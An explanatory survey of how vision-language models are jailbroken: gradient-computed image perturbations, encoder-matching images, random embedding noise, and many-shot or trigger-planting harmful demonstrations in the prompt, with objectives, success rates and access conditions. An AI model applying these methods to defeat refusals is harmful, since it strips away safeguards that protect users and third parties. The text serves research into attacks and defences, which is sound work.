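# Jailbreaking vision-language models with image perturbations and poisoned in-context examples

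## How vision-language models read images, learn from examples and refuse

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this when a user attaches a photograph. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Images that carry a computed pattern of small changes may jailbreak a model, and so may prompts that contain misleading worked examples, sometimes with a hidden trigger. Neither changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use.

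### From pixels to tokens

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A square image 896 pixels on a side therefore holds about 2.4 million numbers. Most VLMs process these numbers with three components, which *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) describes. A vision encoder extracts features from small patches of the image, a connector maps those features into the format that the language model uses internally, and the language model writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, and the model represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers.

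According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896 image into a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14×14 pixels. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16×16, and a linear map turns the result into 256 visual tokens. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, instead uses a two-layer network as the connector in its Qwen3-VL models, which compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. The language model then handles pictures and words in the same way. In the older Qwen 2.5 VL models, for example, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token.

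Text input is discrete because the model has a fixed vocabulary (about 262,000 entries in Gemma 4) with one vector per entry, so no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "car". Image input is nearly continuous, because a small change in a colour value shifts the visual tokens slightly. An attacker has to swap whole tokens to alter a text prompt but can make small changes to 2.4 million colour values in an image at once. Pixel values are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that attackers can treat them as continuous in their calculations and round at the end.

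Not every current model has this three-part design. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter variant with no vision encoder, in which a single matrix multiplication converts raw 48×48 patches into input for the language model. That input is still continuous, but some models turn images into discrete codes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents an open Swiss model that replaces every block of 16×16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so that a 512×512 image becomes 1,024 tokens. A small change to the pixels then either leaves a code unchanged or flips it to a different one. This rounding does not absorb all small changes. Xu and colleagues found that running the image tokenizer at lower numerical precision would flip 7% of the codes, though this does not show whether an attacker could steer such flips.

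### What safety training changes

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. In safety training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and reward replies that human raters or other models prefer, which makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind lists the policy areas as child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. This training changes the model itself, though a company may also add a separate filter around it. The training does not reliably erase what the model knows about these subjects, so an input that lowers the probability of a refusal can make the model comply.

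Researchers can see some of this inside the model. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use a simple calculation. They take the model's internal vectors for text requests that it refused and average them, do the same for requests that it answered, and subtract:

refusal direction = average(refused) − average(answered)

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and the first number alone would be enough to distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Earlier work on text models showed that suppressing this direction removes refusal.

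Most safety training uses text, partly because unsafe images with suitable replies are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences. D'Incà and colleagues write that VLMs typically inherit their refusals from the language model inside them, with little dedicated training on images. The way developers add vision does not guarantee that these refusals carry over fully to images. Qwen, for instance, first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition, then trained all the parts together. A connector can learn from captions to convey what a picture shows without mapping a harmful picture to where the language model represents harmful sentences.

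Text-based refusal seems to carry over partly to images. When D'Incà and colleagues amplified the text-derived refusal direction in three VLMs, refusals rose more for unsafe images than for safe ones at most layers. But the internal vectors for safe and unsafe images both leaned strongly toward refusal, as if the mere presence of an image contributed to it. At one layer of Gemma 3, the amplified model refused 96.4% of safe queries. Subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images, which have almost no content, separated safe images from unsafe ones much better.

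Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the individual units responsible for refusal. In ten VLMs, they found an average of 88 units per model, under 0.01% of the total, whose removal sharply reduced refusal of harmful text. The same search with harmful images found between zero and nine. Five directions captured most of the safety signal for text, while capturing most of it for images took at least fifty. Even the text result complicates the idea of a single refusal direction.

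The gap also shows in behaviour. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the same harmful requests encoded as pictures and as text. The picture version succeeded on 40.9% of requests and the text version on 10.7%.

That experiment hides the request in the image, whereas the attacks covered here mostly leave the harmful request in plain text and use the image to weaken the refusal. The ordinary behaviour of VLMs is more reassuring when the request is typed. Li and colleagues sent ten models harmful typed requests alone, with a blank image, with a harmless photograph and with a harmful picture, among other conditions. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the time in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9% with a harmful one, while Qwen3-VL-2B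 refused more often with any image attached.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found something similar in commercial models. When they attached the same blank image to harmless questions on sensitive topics, refusal rates rose by 23 to 51 percentage points on three of four hosted models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. The effect was absent in three open models and strong in another, so it depends on the model. Because an image can make a model stricter or laxer even without a perturbation, measuring a perturbation's effect requires comparing the perturbed image with an unperturbed one.

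### Gradients and the perturbation budget

A gradient gives, for each input number, how fast a chosen score would rise or fall if that number changed a little. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image.

A harmless example is a score for how strongly a model favours the caption "dog" over "cat". Suppose that changing any one colour value in the image by one level shifts this score by a millionth of a point. Moving one value by 16 levels then adds only 0.000016 points, but moving all 2.4 million values by 16 levels, each in whichever direction raises the score, adds about 38 points. The effects do not add up this exactly in real networks, but this is roughly why many tiny changes can have a large joint effect, and why random noise, in which the changes mostly cancel out, has a much smaller one.

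The list of changes is the perturbation vector, written δ, with one entry per input number. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the general form of the problem for a jailbreak, which in simplified notation reads:

choose δ to maximise P(harmful output given x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. Papers usually write ε as a fraction of the full range. A budget of 16/255 means each colour value may move by at most 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, about 6% of the range. A value of 120 may range from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 can rise only to 255. Changes of this size can be hard to notice in a busy photograph and easier to see in a clear sky.

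The perturbation budget matters more to someone who wants another person's assistant to misbehave, because they have reason to keep the image looking normal. A user who wants a forbidden answer for themselves doesn't need the image to look normal and could upload pure coloured static. A perturbation can also be applied to the model's internal vectors instead of the pixels, but only by someone running the model, so an outsider can't do this to a hosted service.

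In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with a downloadable model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box case, in which the attacker knows one part of the system, such as the vision encoder. This is realistic for VLMs because developers often build on the same public encoders. An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can compute the perturbation on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target.

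Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access. It is easy to read too much into that count because the black-box group includes attacks that use readable text in images and need no gradients.

A universal perturbation works across many requests or images on the same model, while a transferable attack works on models other than the one the attacker used to compute it. An attack can be universal without being transferable. For example, one image could make an open model answer a hundred different requests it would otherwise refuse, but have no effect on any other model.

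Papers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which a judge, usually another AI model, rates the attack as successful. The counting rules vary. Azulay and colleagues count a request as a success if any of five attempts works, so an attack with an independent 20% chance per attempt would have an ASR of 67%.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains three photographs of leaves, each followed by the tree's Latin name, and then a fourth photograph with no name, the model will probably answer with a Latin name, even without being told to. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each example, an input with its answer, is called a demonstration. Demonstrations work because the model computes each new token from everything earlier in the prompt,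 so they change the probabilities of what comes next. Without them, the model returns to its usual behaviour.

The same ability can work against safety training. If the demonstrations show an assistant answering requests it should refuse, the model may continue the pattern and comply. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) classify this kind of manipulation as a separate family of attacks from image perturbations.

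Demonstrations can also teach a conditional rule. For example, a prompt might contain a dozen product photographs labelled "good" or "poor". The labels are accurate, except that every photograph with a small blue square in the corner is labelled "good", whatever its quality. A model that picks up this pattern will label a new photograph accurately unless it has a blue square. The square is called a trigger, and a planted behaviour that stays hidden until the trigger appears is called a backdoor.

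The term backdoor comes from attacks on training, where someone adds poisoned examples to the data and the rule ends up in the model's weights, where it remains for every later user. Poisoning one component can be enough. Jain and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers put a backdoor into a vision encoder, and any VLM built on that encoder would inherit it.

### Four attacks and who could mount them

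Papers often run these attacks together under words such as "poisoning" or "backdoor", yet they need different kinds of access and leave different traces.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Needs a trigger? | Changes the weights? | Who could mount it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | An image with computed changes | No | No | A user, or a third party whose image the model reads |
| Harmful demonstrations | Worked examples of compliance | No | No | A user, a supplier of example prompts, or a third party whose document enters the prompt |
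| Demonstrations that plant a trigger | Worked examples that tie a behaviour to a mark | Yes | No | A supplier of example prompts, or a third party whose document enters the prompt |
| Trained backdoor | Poisoned training data or a poisoned component | Yes | Yes | Someone who controls training data or a reused component |

A user who controls the whole prompt can try both perturbed images and harmful demonstrations, but gains little from a trigger because there is nobody to hide the behaviour from. A trigger is more useful when one person supplies the examples and another asks the question. A company might take its demonstrations from a shared library, or fetch them automatically from a database that outsiders can edit. If an attacker had poisoned those demonstrations, the model would seem normal in testing and misbehave only on inputs containing the trigger.

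A third party who supplies an image or document has less control and may not know the question that will accompany the file or the company's instructions to the model. Universal perturbations therefore matter a great deal to this attacker. Worked examples in a document must also reach the model in a form that it will imitate rather than just summarise.

Someone who controls training data has the most lasting influence but usually needs to control data at the time of use as well. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security risks in healthcare AI, notes that backdoor attacks require both, because somebody has to put the trigger into the input. Jain and colleagues cite an exception, a 2025 attack whose trigger is an ordinary topic of conversation, so innocent users set it off themselves.

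Poisoned demonstrations do not fit neatly into the usual division between poisoning and evasion attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens when the model is in use. Poisoned demonstrations teach the model through corrupted examples, as poisoning does, but they do so while the model is in use. A defender who checks only the training data will therefore miss them, but may be able to remove them by controlling what enters the prompt.

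### Three disputes

Researchers disagree on whether these attacks work on models that the attacker cannot inspect. Jain and colleagues report that images perturbed using open encoders caused Google's Bard chatbot to misdescribe them in 2023. Getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse may well be harder than getting it to misdescribe an image, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a negative result on that task. If perturbations do not transfer to closed models, they mainly threaten open models, whose users can often weaken the safety training in other ways.

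Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured success comes from the attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 79.2% of harmful text requests with no image and no attack, so an attack success rate of about 21% on that model could mean that the attack had no effect.

The third dispute is whether defences work against an attacker who knows about them, and how much they reduce the model's usefulness. For example, a model that refused every request with an image attached would be safe from perturbed images, but it couldn't be used to read images at all.

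## The case that altered images defeat safety training

A safety-trained model can still produce the answers it was trained to refuse, and anyone who has its weights can use gradients to find changes to an image that make a refusal less likely. An image has so many colour values that some combination of small changes may nearly always make the model comply, however careful the training was. Measurements on open models support this argument. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, and found that one altered image raised the share of harmful requests that drew a clear policy violation from 9.2% to 47.5%.

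### How an attacker computes the image

An attacker cannot compute a gradient for "compliance" directly, because compliance is a judgement about a whole reply. Instead the attacker picks a stand-in, usually some text that the model would write only if it had stopped refusing, and raises the probability of that text. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, write out the objective that most of these attacks share. With δ for the changes and ε for the budget, as before, it is roughly:

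choose δ to minimise −log P(target text given x + δ and the request), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Minimising the negative logarithm of the probability is the same as maximising the probability, but it turns a product over tokens into a sum, which is easier to work with. Suppose the target is a harmless three-word caption and the model gives its words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The caption has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. If small changes to the image raise the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the caption's probability rises to 0.036 and the loss falls to 3.3.

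The attacker computes the gradient of this loss, moves every colour value slightly in the direction that lowers it, and clips any value outside the budget or the valid range. The gradient changes with the image, so the attacker repeats these steps many times. This is projected gradient descent, which researchers had long used to fool image classifiers. To get a universal image, the attacker adds up the loss over many requests or many target texts, so that the image is not fitted to only one.

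At each step, the attacker has the model score each word of the target as if it had already written the words before it. This is faster than having the model write a reply, but it later turned out to weaken some of the attacks.

### A linear example

A variation on the earlier "dog" and "cat" example quantifies the gap between aligned and random changes. Suppose a score for complying is a weighted sum of the input numbers, which are pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 224×224-pixel image in three colours has 150,528 such numbers. Let every weight have a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.031.

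All changes aligned with the weights: 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.7

Changes with random signs (typical size): √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.012

The square root appears because random contributions mostly cancel. If the score is the log-odds of complying, a model that refuses 95% of the time would refuse only about 14% of the time after the aligned change, but still 94.9% after a typical random change in the attacker's favour. The aligned change is about 388 times as strong as the random one, and 388 is the square root of the number of inputs. For an 896×896-pixel image, the ratio would be about 1,550.

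The example shows why safety training is difficult. Developers can show the model only a tiny sample of the images within the budget of any photograph, and the attacker needs just one that works. But the example does not prove that every model is breakable. If training made the weights ten times smaller, the aligned shift would be 0.47, and the model would still refuse about 92% of the time. Experiments are needed to measure how sensitive real models are.

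### One image for many requests

Researchers worked out the main variants in 2023 and early 2024, on models that are now several generations old. In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) describe how these early attacks differed in their choice of target text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues fixed the opening of a harmful reply and adjusted the image until the model was likely to produce it. Luke Bailey and colleagues made models write text of the attacker's choosing, which need not be harmful. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used a small set of hateful sentences that answered no particular request, hoping that one image would make the model more willing to write harmful text in general. Zhenxing Niu and colleagues aimed for replies that begin by agreeing to the request. All of these attacks need gradients from the model's output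 back to the image's pixels.

Wang and colleagues reran Qi's attack on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, using 100 harmful requests that had not been used to compute the image. Human reviewers counted a reply as a success only if it was relevant and useful to the requester. The attack succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 37% when there was no attack. Many of the failures were hostile replies that didn't help the requester. For example, when asked for a computer virus, the model produced a tirade about humans as carriers of a virus.

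An image aimed at agreement did better, with 83% success, but it had the opposite fault: the model sometimes agreed to the request and then wrote something harmless. On requests about harm to humanity as a whole, this image succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the model with no attack. The percentages in that category all fit a sample of 15 replies, so the drop may be only from five successes to one. Both faults occur because the attacker optimises the image for a stand-in for harm, which the model can produce without producing the harm itself.

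Kim and colleagues found a further problem with targets like Qi's, which comes from the shortcut described above. While the attacker computes the image, the model receives the earlier words of a hateful sentence and only has to predict the next one. Those earlier words may be partly responsible for the hateful output. To check, Kim and colleagues gave two VLMs unaltered images with the beginnings of sentences, sorted by how abusive the wording was. The mildest beginnings led to almost no harmful continuations, while the most abusive led to harmful continuations about 20% of the time. An image computed this way may therefore make the model continue abusive text without making it answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

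Their own method, Benign-to-Toxic, pairs harmless context with abusive target words for part of the optimisation, so the image alone has to push the model towards toxic output. Each colour value could change by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its range. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions in mostly polite language, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 16.9% of LLaVA-1.5's replies with the unaltered image, 25.5% with an image computed the old way and 58.6% with the new one. On openly abusive prompts, the figures were 12.9%, 35.5% and 40.5%. The new method's advantage over the old one therefore falls from 33 percentage points to 5 when the prompt is already toxic, as their explanation predicts.

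These results are among the better evidence for the threat because Kim and colleagues compared each altered image with the same image unaltered, used one image for all requests, and scored the replies with four different judges. All four judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they disagreed widely about the size of the effect. For InstructBLIP, another open VLM, success on AdvBench rose from 62.1% to 83.6% according to Llama Guard 3 and from 14.3% to 76.4% according to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of the gain may also come from abusive replies rather than help with the request, since InstructBLIP's replies became more obscene and less fluent as Kim and colleagues gave the new objective more weight.

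### Attacks on image and text together

The 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues combines the two kinds of target. They first computed an image that made hateful text likely. They then adjusted the image further while computing extra text to append to the request, this time to make the model likely to agree. On MiniGPT-4 this succeeded on 96% of the 100 requests, the highest rate in their tests. The image started as random noise rather than a photograph, and the paper gives no perturbation budget, so the result applies only where the image need not look normal.

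Most of that success did not need the extra text, since the rate was 89% with the image alone and both kinds of target. When Wang and colleagues aimed for agreement, 50% of requests succeeded if they changed only the text, which is discrete input, and 83% if they changed only the image, which is continuous. This is good evidence that images are easier to exploit than text, though it comes from a single model.

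However, more continuous input does not always give the attacker more control. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the extra text with a second computed image. The second image took up more tokens than the text, but the attack became weaker in all four categories of request they tested. For disinformation, the success rate fell from 95.6% to 68.9%. They suggest that two images with the same purpose drown out the request, and that a model trained on single images handles a pair badly.

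Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, alternated between adjusting the image to suit the current text and adjusting the text to suit the current image. They set no limit on the changes to the image. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack succeeded on 80% of unseen requests to LLaVA-7B and 85% of those to MiniGPT-v2-7B. Their main comparison was with other attacks rather than with the same requests without an attack, so it does not show how many of the successful requests the models would have answered anyway.

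The figures for single inputs count against the view that images are the weak point. Computed text alone reached 75% and 77% on the two models, while a computed image alone reached only 46% and 66%. But the image was computed with Qi's target of hateful sentences and the text with agreement as its target, so both the input and the target differ. The 2024 comparison is the fairer test of image against text because it held the target fixed. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of target matters about as much as the choice of input.

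### Attacks that need only the vision encoder

Shayegani and colleagues attacked the picture's meaning instead of the model's reply. Two images to which the vision encoder gives nearly the same vector look nearly the same to the language model behind it. The attacker takes a picture of a forbidden subject, computes its vector, and adjusts an ordinary-looking image until its vector matches:

choose δ to minimise the distance between encoder(x + δ) and encoder(target picture)

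A harmless version would be a photograph of a beach, altered so that its vector matches a bicycle's. If a user attached it and asked how to repair "this", the model would explain how to repair a bicycle. In the jailbreak, the text is a similarly vague question and the image supplies the forbidden subject. Safety training on text is then unlikely to trigger a refusal, because the text contains nothing harmful.

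The attacker needs the encoder but not the language model. Shayegani and colleagues used CLIP, a public encoder from OpenAI that many early VLMs contained. Three people judged the replies to 6,400 queries in eight forbidden categories, without seeing the inputs. The best images succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower rate to LLaMA-Adapter V2's poorer understanding of images, and caution against reading it as a sign of better safety. The published algorithm doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, and stops once the two vectors are close enough.

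Attacks that matched the image to the vector of a forbidden phrase, instead of a forbidden picture, succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its vector space, so an image altered to match text probably resembles no image that the language model has learned to interpret.

Unlike the other attacks, this one should work at most about as well as showing the model the undisguised target picture, since the encoder barely distinguishes the altered image from it. The perturbation hides the picture from people and from filters that inspect the pixels. The jailbreak itself depends on the model responding to forbidden content in a picture when it would refuse the same content in text. Better safety training on images could remove that weakness without making the model any less sensitive to small changes.

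### Random noise

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found that random changes can jailbreak text models, although the linear example suggests such changes should have almost no effect. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens of a harmful request, let the model answer, and tried again with fresh noise if it refused. In six open text-only models, this eventually produced harmful answers to all 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The first success usually came within a minute on one graphics processor. The method uses no gradients and doesn't change the weights, but the attacker must be able to alter the token vectors directly.

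In the headline figure of 100%, a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Even without noise, the models answered an average of 48% of the requests when given 20 attempts at each. Mistral-7B answered 99%, so noise could add almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B is a much better test because it answered only 8% without noise, and the noise broke every request within 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most resistant. The noise broke 93% of its requests within 20 attempts, but the last few took up to 160, and that many attempts would raise the success rate of almost any attack.

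Some of the requests are also fairly mild. Those that succeeded only with the noise attack included requests for a personal treatment plan for a patient and for a bot that recommends investments. The noise attack also worked on more alarming requests. Dubey and colleagues read every answer that their AI judge marked as harmful.

The size of the noise is a likely explanation for the conflict with the linear example. Repetition cannot explain it, because the best of 160 random changes in that example would shift the score by only about 0.03. The noise ranged from 6% of the length of the prompt's vectors to more than double it, depending on the model. Noise on that scale produces inputs far from any in the training data, where a linear approximation no longer applies. The attacker needs only one usable answer, even though much of the output was nonsense or in the wrong language.

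The models in this experiment cannot process images, so it provides no direct evidence about VLMs. An image also gives an attacker less control, because changes to the pixels reach the language model only through the encoder and do not alter the vectors of the typed request. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that refusal can break down without a carefully targeted perturbation, at least in small models.

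| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access needed | Models | Pixel budget | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful target text (Qi's attack, rerun by Wang and colleagues in 2024) | Image | Whole model | MiniGPT-4 | Not stated | 64% | 37% with no attack |
| Benign-to-Toxic (Kim and colleagues) | Image | Whole model | LLaVA-1.5; InstructBLIP | 32/255 | 47.5%; 76.4% | 9.2%; 14.3% with the unaltered image |
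| Joint attack of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Image and text | Whole model | MiniGPT-4 | Not stated | 96% | 37% with no attack |
| Joint attack of 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Image and text | Whole model | LLaVA-7B; MiniGPT-v2-7B | No limit | 80%; 85% | 75%; 77% with computed text alone |
| Encoder matching (Shayegani and colleagues) | Image, with a vague question | Vision encoder | LLaVA; LLaMA-Adapter V2 | None in the algorithm | 87%; 63% | Under 1% when matched to text |
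| Random noise (Dubey and colleagues) | Vectors of the text prompt | Control over the model's internal input | Six text-only models | Does not apply | 100%, in up to 160 attempts | 48% on average without noise, in 20 attempts |

The rates do not rank the attacks, because the researchers used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts.

### Why an image can switch off a refusal

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model recognizes a harmful request accompanied by an image but still fails to refuse it. Another explanation is that the image keeps the model from recognizing the harm. They point out that support for this explanation came mainly from tests that moved the harmful part of the request from the text into a picture. In such tests, the model may fail to interpret the picture,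 especially when the subject is abstract, such as fraud.

Wei and colleagues therefore kept the request in text and openly harmful. In three open VLMs, they recorded the internal vector at the end of the prompt, just before the reply, for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction in which these vectors varied most separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the direction with the next most variation separated refusals from answers. So the model represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones even when it answered them.

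They then measured how far an image pushes a request towards being answered:

jailbreak direction = average(answered harmful requests) − average(refused harmful requests), scaled to length 1

jailbreak-related shift = the part of (vector with image − vector without image) that lies along this direction

Suppose the average for refused requests is (1, 1) and the average for answered ones is (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the jailbreak direction is (0.6, 0.8). If adding an image moves a request from (1, 2) to (3, 3), the change is (2, 1) and the shift along the jailbreak direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Another image might move the request just as far in a different direction, say because it shows a cat, and produce a shift near zero.

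In the middle and later layers, shifts were larger for requests the model answered than for requests it refused, and near zero for harmless inputs. Wei and colleagues also added varying amounts of visual noise to harmful pictures. As more of the picture became visible, both the shift and the success rate rose. Pictures more closely related to the request had a similar effect.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The model chooses the first word of its reply from the last vector, so vectors sorted by outcome are bound to differ there. The harmless requests also came from a different dataset, so some of their separation from the harmful ones may reflect style or subject. Wei and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. They took requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and shifted their vectors along the jailbreak direction, which turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of them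 into jailbreaks. Removing the shift from successful attacks, which is also the basis of a defence, lowered their success rate. Movement along this direction therefore seems to cause compliance, at least in that model.

This explanation is much less certain for computed perturbations. The intervention used AI-generated pictures with harmful keywords printed beside them, which involve no gradients. Only one of the test sets contained images computed with gradients, and it combined them with the same kind of pictures and keywords. This combination succeeded on 76.1% of requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 84.9% for the pictures and keywords alone. The samples may not match exactly, but there is no sign that the gradients added anything. The study is therefore good evidence about how meaningful images weaken refusals, but only suggestive evidence about perturbations.

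The claim that models recognise the harm also rests on the safety warnings in many jailbroken replies. Wei and colleagues found these warnings by searching for keywords. Their list includes specific terms such as "illegal" but also stock phrases such as "it is important to note", which appear in harmless answers too. The search therefore probably overstates how often models recognised the danger.

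Azulay and colleagues provide evidence for the rival view that the model fails to detect the harm. They measured the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much newer model, as it processed pictures of harmful objects. When they replaced the harmful object with another one but kept the instruction about the original, the signal almost vanished in the later layers, where it is normally strongest. This model's refusals seem to depend on what the image shows.

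The two findings are compatible because they concern different attacks. A model can recognise a request that is openly harmful in the text and still be pushed into answering it, but when the harm is disguised in the picture, there may be nothing for the model to recognise. Encoder matching probably falls between the two, since the model receives the forbidden subject in a form it has had little safety training on.

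A third explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed images that force a VLM to give a preset reply, then changed the question. With an ordinary gradient attack on InternVL-2.5, the image forced the reply 92.8% of the time with the original question but only 3.5% of the time with questions unrelated to the picture. The words of the reply drew mainly on the image tokens when the image kept working, but not when it failed. When Wang and colleagues added this attention pattern to the attack's objective, success with unrelated questions rose to 95.7%.

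Deliberately changing the attention pattern also changed the result, so the link is more than a correlation. It helps explain why some images work across requests and others work for only one. But forcing a preset reply is easier than getting a useful answer to a harmful request. An image that completely dominates attention can force the same sentence every time, whereas a jailbreak still needs the model to attend to the question. Qi's image had this problem when it made MiniGPT-4 hostile and unhelpful. The attention account and the representation shift may also describe the same event at different points in the network, since an image can move the final vector by drawing more attention.

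### From open weights to deployed systems

A computed image adds little for someone who wants forbidden answers from an open model. Dubey and colleagues compared their noise with attacks that tamper with the model itself. Across the six text models, removing the directions associated with refusal succeeded on an average of 93.7% of requests, and disabling the units associated with refusal succeeded on 91.3%. A person with the weights can do either once and then use the model normally. Success against an open model therefore confirms that safety training cannot restrain a determined owner of the weights, which these attacks already show without an adversarial image.

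White-box results matter more when the attacker and the operator are different people. A company may run an open model without changes. An outsider who downloads the same weights cannot alter the company's copy, but can use them to compute an image and send it to the company's model. Shayegani and colleagues tested a version of this in which an innocent user asks for help with a cover letter, a shopping message or an email requesting a day off, and an altered image from elsewhere inserts the attacker's content into the reply. Their best images did this 81% of the time on LLaVA and 42% of the time on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

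The outsider does have to guess what the company has changed. Further training, different instructions or a different way of resizing images would alter the function that the attacker optimised against. Separate filters on inputs and outputs are a further obstacle, and the rates above are for models without them. Attacks on the encoder are also less promising than in 2023. Some developers now train the encoder with the rest of the model or do without one, so a public encoder may not match what the company runs.

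A successful white-box attack shows at most that some image could probably jailbreak a closed model of the same general kind. An attacker would still have to find that image without the model's gradients, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their attack transferred poorly to other models.

The highest rates are also weaker evidence because the models attacked were old. MiniGPT-4 complied with 37% of harmful requests before anyone attacked it, so its safety training was already weak. Newer open models resist ordinary harmful images far better. The pictures and keywords that Wei and colleagues used succeeded on 84.9% of requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 14.9% to Qwen2-VL-7B. But a model that resists ordinary images may not resist computed ones. When Wang and colleagues attacked the still newer Qwen2.5-VL in 2026, an ordinary gradient attack forced the preset reply only 26.8% of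 the time, even with the original question. Their improved objective forced it 88% of the time, and 66.2% of the time with unrelated questions.

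## The case that harmful examples in the prompt defeat safety training

Anyone who can send a long prompt to a closed model can try this attack, because writing harmful examples, unlike computing an adversarial image, requires no gradients. The attack exploits in-context learning, which developers could not remove without making their models much less useful.

### From a few examples to hundreds

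The attack began with text-only models. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues placed examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. GPT-4 complied with none of the requests in AdvBench when given zero or one example, 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. Vicuna, an open model with weaker safety training, complied with 1% without examples and 87% with ten. The examples therefore account for nearly all of the attack's success.

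The open models of 2023 had room for only ten or fifteen examples in a prompt. Once developers had built models that could read whole books, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), tried hundreds. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples did nothing and 256 worked consistently. They found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−average log P(harmful answer after n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

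C sets the starting level, α sets the speed of learning, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. Suppose K is zero, α is 0.5, and a harmful answer starts with a probability of 1%, which makes the left-hand side 4.6. Quadrupling the number of examples halves that to 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Quadrupling again gives 1.15, or about 32%.

Performance on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions improved with the number of examples in the same way. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning. They also measured the attack at several stages of safety training, which made harmful answers less likely when there were few examples, but each added example still helped the attack as much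 as before. An attacker therefore needed a longer prompt, which is a real obstacle only if the model or the operator limits prompt length.

The examples do not have to cover the subject of the final request. When the final request concerned deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This matters because an attacker may be unable to write a convincing example of the answer they want.

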